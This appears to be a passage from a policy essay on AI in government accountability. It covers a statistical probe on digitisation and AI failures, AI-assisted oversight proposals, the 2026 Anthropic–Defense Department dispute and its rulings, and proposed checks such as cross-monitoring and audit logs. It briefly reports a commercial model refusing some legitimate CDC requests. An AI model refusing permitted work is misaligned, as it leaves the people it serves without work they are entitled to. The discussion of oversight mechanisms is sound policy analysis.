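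More digitised administration was associated with fewer publicly known failures. In the main estimate, which uses 80 observations, a rise of 0.1 in the online services score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. This result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. A second method gave a result that was significant at the 5 percent level, but it could use only 48 observations, from the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others.

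Niu accepts that a government that is good at running online services may also be good at preventing AI failures, or at fixing them before they do harm. An empty record could therefore mean that a state has no failures or that it hides them all. He replies that in the Netherlands and Australia, which were highly digitised, harm built up for a long time before it drew much public attention. However, two scandals cannot show how common this is, and both eventually came out.

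The data have other weaknesses. The database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, and a government's online services could hardly hide many of those. The United Nations publishes its index only every second year, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. Niu also found no link between digitisation and the number of incidents per person. He says that estimate covers only the years with a recorded incident, but it uses all 80 observations, so it is hard to tell what it measures. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe, and his argument depends much more on the reasoning about drafts and summaries than on these figures.

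### AI that helps the overseers

AI could also make government easier to inspect. Caputo traces the difficulty of inspecting it to 1887, when Congress created the first modern federal regulator, for the railways. Expert agencies could handle complicated problems, but judges, legislators and voters could not easily follow what they did. Courts and Congress responded by demanding records and written reasons, and these requirements grew until they became hard to follow too. A recent revision of an air pollution standard took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages.

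Caputo thinks AI could make all this easier to understand. It could explain technical material in plain language, search a huge record and pick out the assumptions a decision depends on. Judges and committee staff, who today often only confirm that the paperwork exists, could then question the substance of a decision. Inspectors general with a fifth fewer staff could screen every contract instead of a sample. People without lawyers could get help writing complaints, which would make it easier for them to alert overseers to a problem.

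Caputo proposes three changes to the law. An agency would have to keep a dossier on each AI system it uses in official action, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Judges would defer to an agency if it had properly audited its AI, rather than because of its expertise, as they often did in the past.

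The audit is the weak point of the last proposal. When the Justice Department reviewed the FBI's disruption programs in 1974, it relied on the FBI's own summaries and missed the worst facts. A court could make the same mistake if it accepts an agency's audit of its own AI. Outside auditors would need access to the system itself and to the cases it had handled.

AI mainly helps overseers by giving them information, which Hoover's attorneys general lacked but Hungary's Constitutional Court already had. Agencies can also use AI to bury awkward facts in far more text than before. If an agency and its auditor use the same model, both may miss the same things.

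### Anthropic and the Defense Department

As AI takes over work that officials used to do, the companies that supply it join those who can refuse government requests. Anthropic refused in 2026, and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, punished it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

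The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. While these limits were in force, the department gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

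In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The following January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include this term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

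At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

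Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August Lin ruled that the government could choose another supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat to national security.

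In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the company's free speech claim. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, compares the opinions in detail. The law covers a risk that someone will "manipulate" a system or "deny" its operation, and the majority held that neither word requires a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant saboteurs who act by deception, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor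 willing to enforce limits that the department found unreasonable.

The government's worry about reliability has some basis. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths before anyone fixed it. At a hearing in May, one of the judges who later sided with the government worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and another called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both concerns apply to every supplier's models, so they are a better reason to test models carefully than to exclude one company.

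On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. While the case continued, the department kept removing Claude and planned to finish by the end of September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

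### Who should set the limits

One argument for leaving such limits to the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. A company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid something voters want, or drop its limits when its owners change. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to letting a supplier that the military depends on keep control over lawful uses of its technology.

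After the designation, Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Its case for these exceptions is that a manufacturer knows best where its product fails and need not sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. That argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, where the dispute was partly about reliability, than for surveillance, where the dispute was mainly about what the law should allow.

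The limits set by the phrase "all lawful uses" depend on who decides what is lawful. In secret work, this is usually a lawyer in the executive branch. During the Iran-Contra affair, the CIA's lawyer interpreted a duty to notify Congress in a "timely" way as allowing the agency to wait until the operation had succeeded. The phrase therefore protects citizens only to the extent that courts, committees and inspectors can check how the executive interprets the law, and several of those checks have weakened since 2025.

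This is a reason to write better laws, but it does not give a company the right to make them. Rules on surveillance of citizens and on weapons that kill without a human decision should come from a legislature and apply to every supplier. Congress is part of the elected government, but a contract between a company and a cabinet department leaves it out, whichever side prevails. A company's limits also cover only its own product, so a department that dislikes them can buy from another supplier.

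Until such laws exist, a supplier's refusal is useful mainly as a warning to the public. Much of what the public knows about the terms the department wanted came out because Anthropic refused them and sued. A supplier will refuse only if it can withstand the consequences. Losing the contract is a normal business risk, but losing every customer that also works for the military could ruin many firms. In asking for the rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The department regards the exclusion as a precaution, not a punishment, but a supplier deciding whether to object would face the same loss either way.

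### Proposed checks and their weak points

Forethought proposes that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help users break it. This would catch some of the plainest abuses in the earlier cases, such as break-ins that the FBI itself considered illegal. It would have done little against Orbán, whose majority changed the law first. Lawyers also disagree about what laws mean, as they did about whether the Boland Amendment covered the National Security Council, and a system that picks one reading is deciding a question that a court should decide. A user can also mislead the system by describing an illegal operation as an approved one. As a workable compromise, the system could refuse in clear cases and, in doubtful ones, require a named official's signed order and send a copy to an outside monitor.

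Developers can also publish the behaviour rules they train a system to follow, often called a model spec. Outsiders can then test whether the system obeys them and notice when the company changes them. But governments often use a different version. The terms for Anthropic's Claude Gov, for example, were looser than its commercial terms. Citizens cannot test a classified system, so the company would have to show a legislative committee how the government's version differs. In 2025 Forethought found it somewhat reassuring that governments cannot alter a supplier's terms of service on their own. The Defense Department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company and shut it out of defence work.

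Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would keep one company's faults or ambitions from affecting the whole military. But it also weakens suppliers as a check on the government, because an official who can choose among five companies needs only one that will agree. Hegseth made this point when he mentioned his other suppliers. The arrangement would work better if the law set the same limits for all suppliers. It would also work better if one company's system checked another's output, which would be like having two independent monitors, either of whom can report.

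Logs are probably the most useful of the proposed checks, as long as someone outside the agency can read them. Niu wants each important AI-drafted decision to include a record of which documents the system used, which it found but left out, and why. An auditor could then see whether the system regularly leaves out one kind of evidence. He would also attach a counter-argument to each draft and require officials to look at the evidence before approving it, though busy people may learn to click through both without reading. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Someone with no stake in the agency's reputation, such as GAO or a congressional intelligence committee, should hold a copy of such records.

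Logs also have dangers, because they would contain secrets and a leader could search them for employees who had asked awkward questions, much as Hoover could search his files. The rules would have to bar an agency's leaders from using the logs against their staff. The duty to keep logs, like any duty to keep records, would also have to cover private contractors.

Courts and legislatures also need AI as good as the executive's, or they will not be able to check what the executive's AI produces. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. The agency is part of the executive branch, so Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts. They would also need staff who understand the AI's output.

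Wider access also lets more people misuse dangerous abilities. Forethought would therefore share general analysis and planning tools with the public where possible, and otherwise at least with auditors and the legislature. It would not let a small group of officials develop weapons with AI unless other parts of the government oversaw the work.
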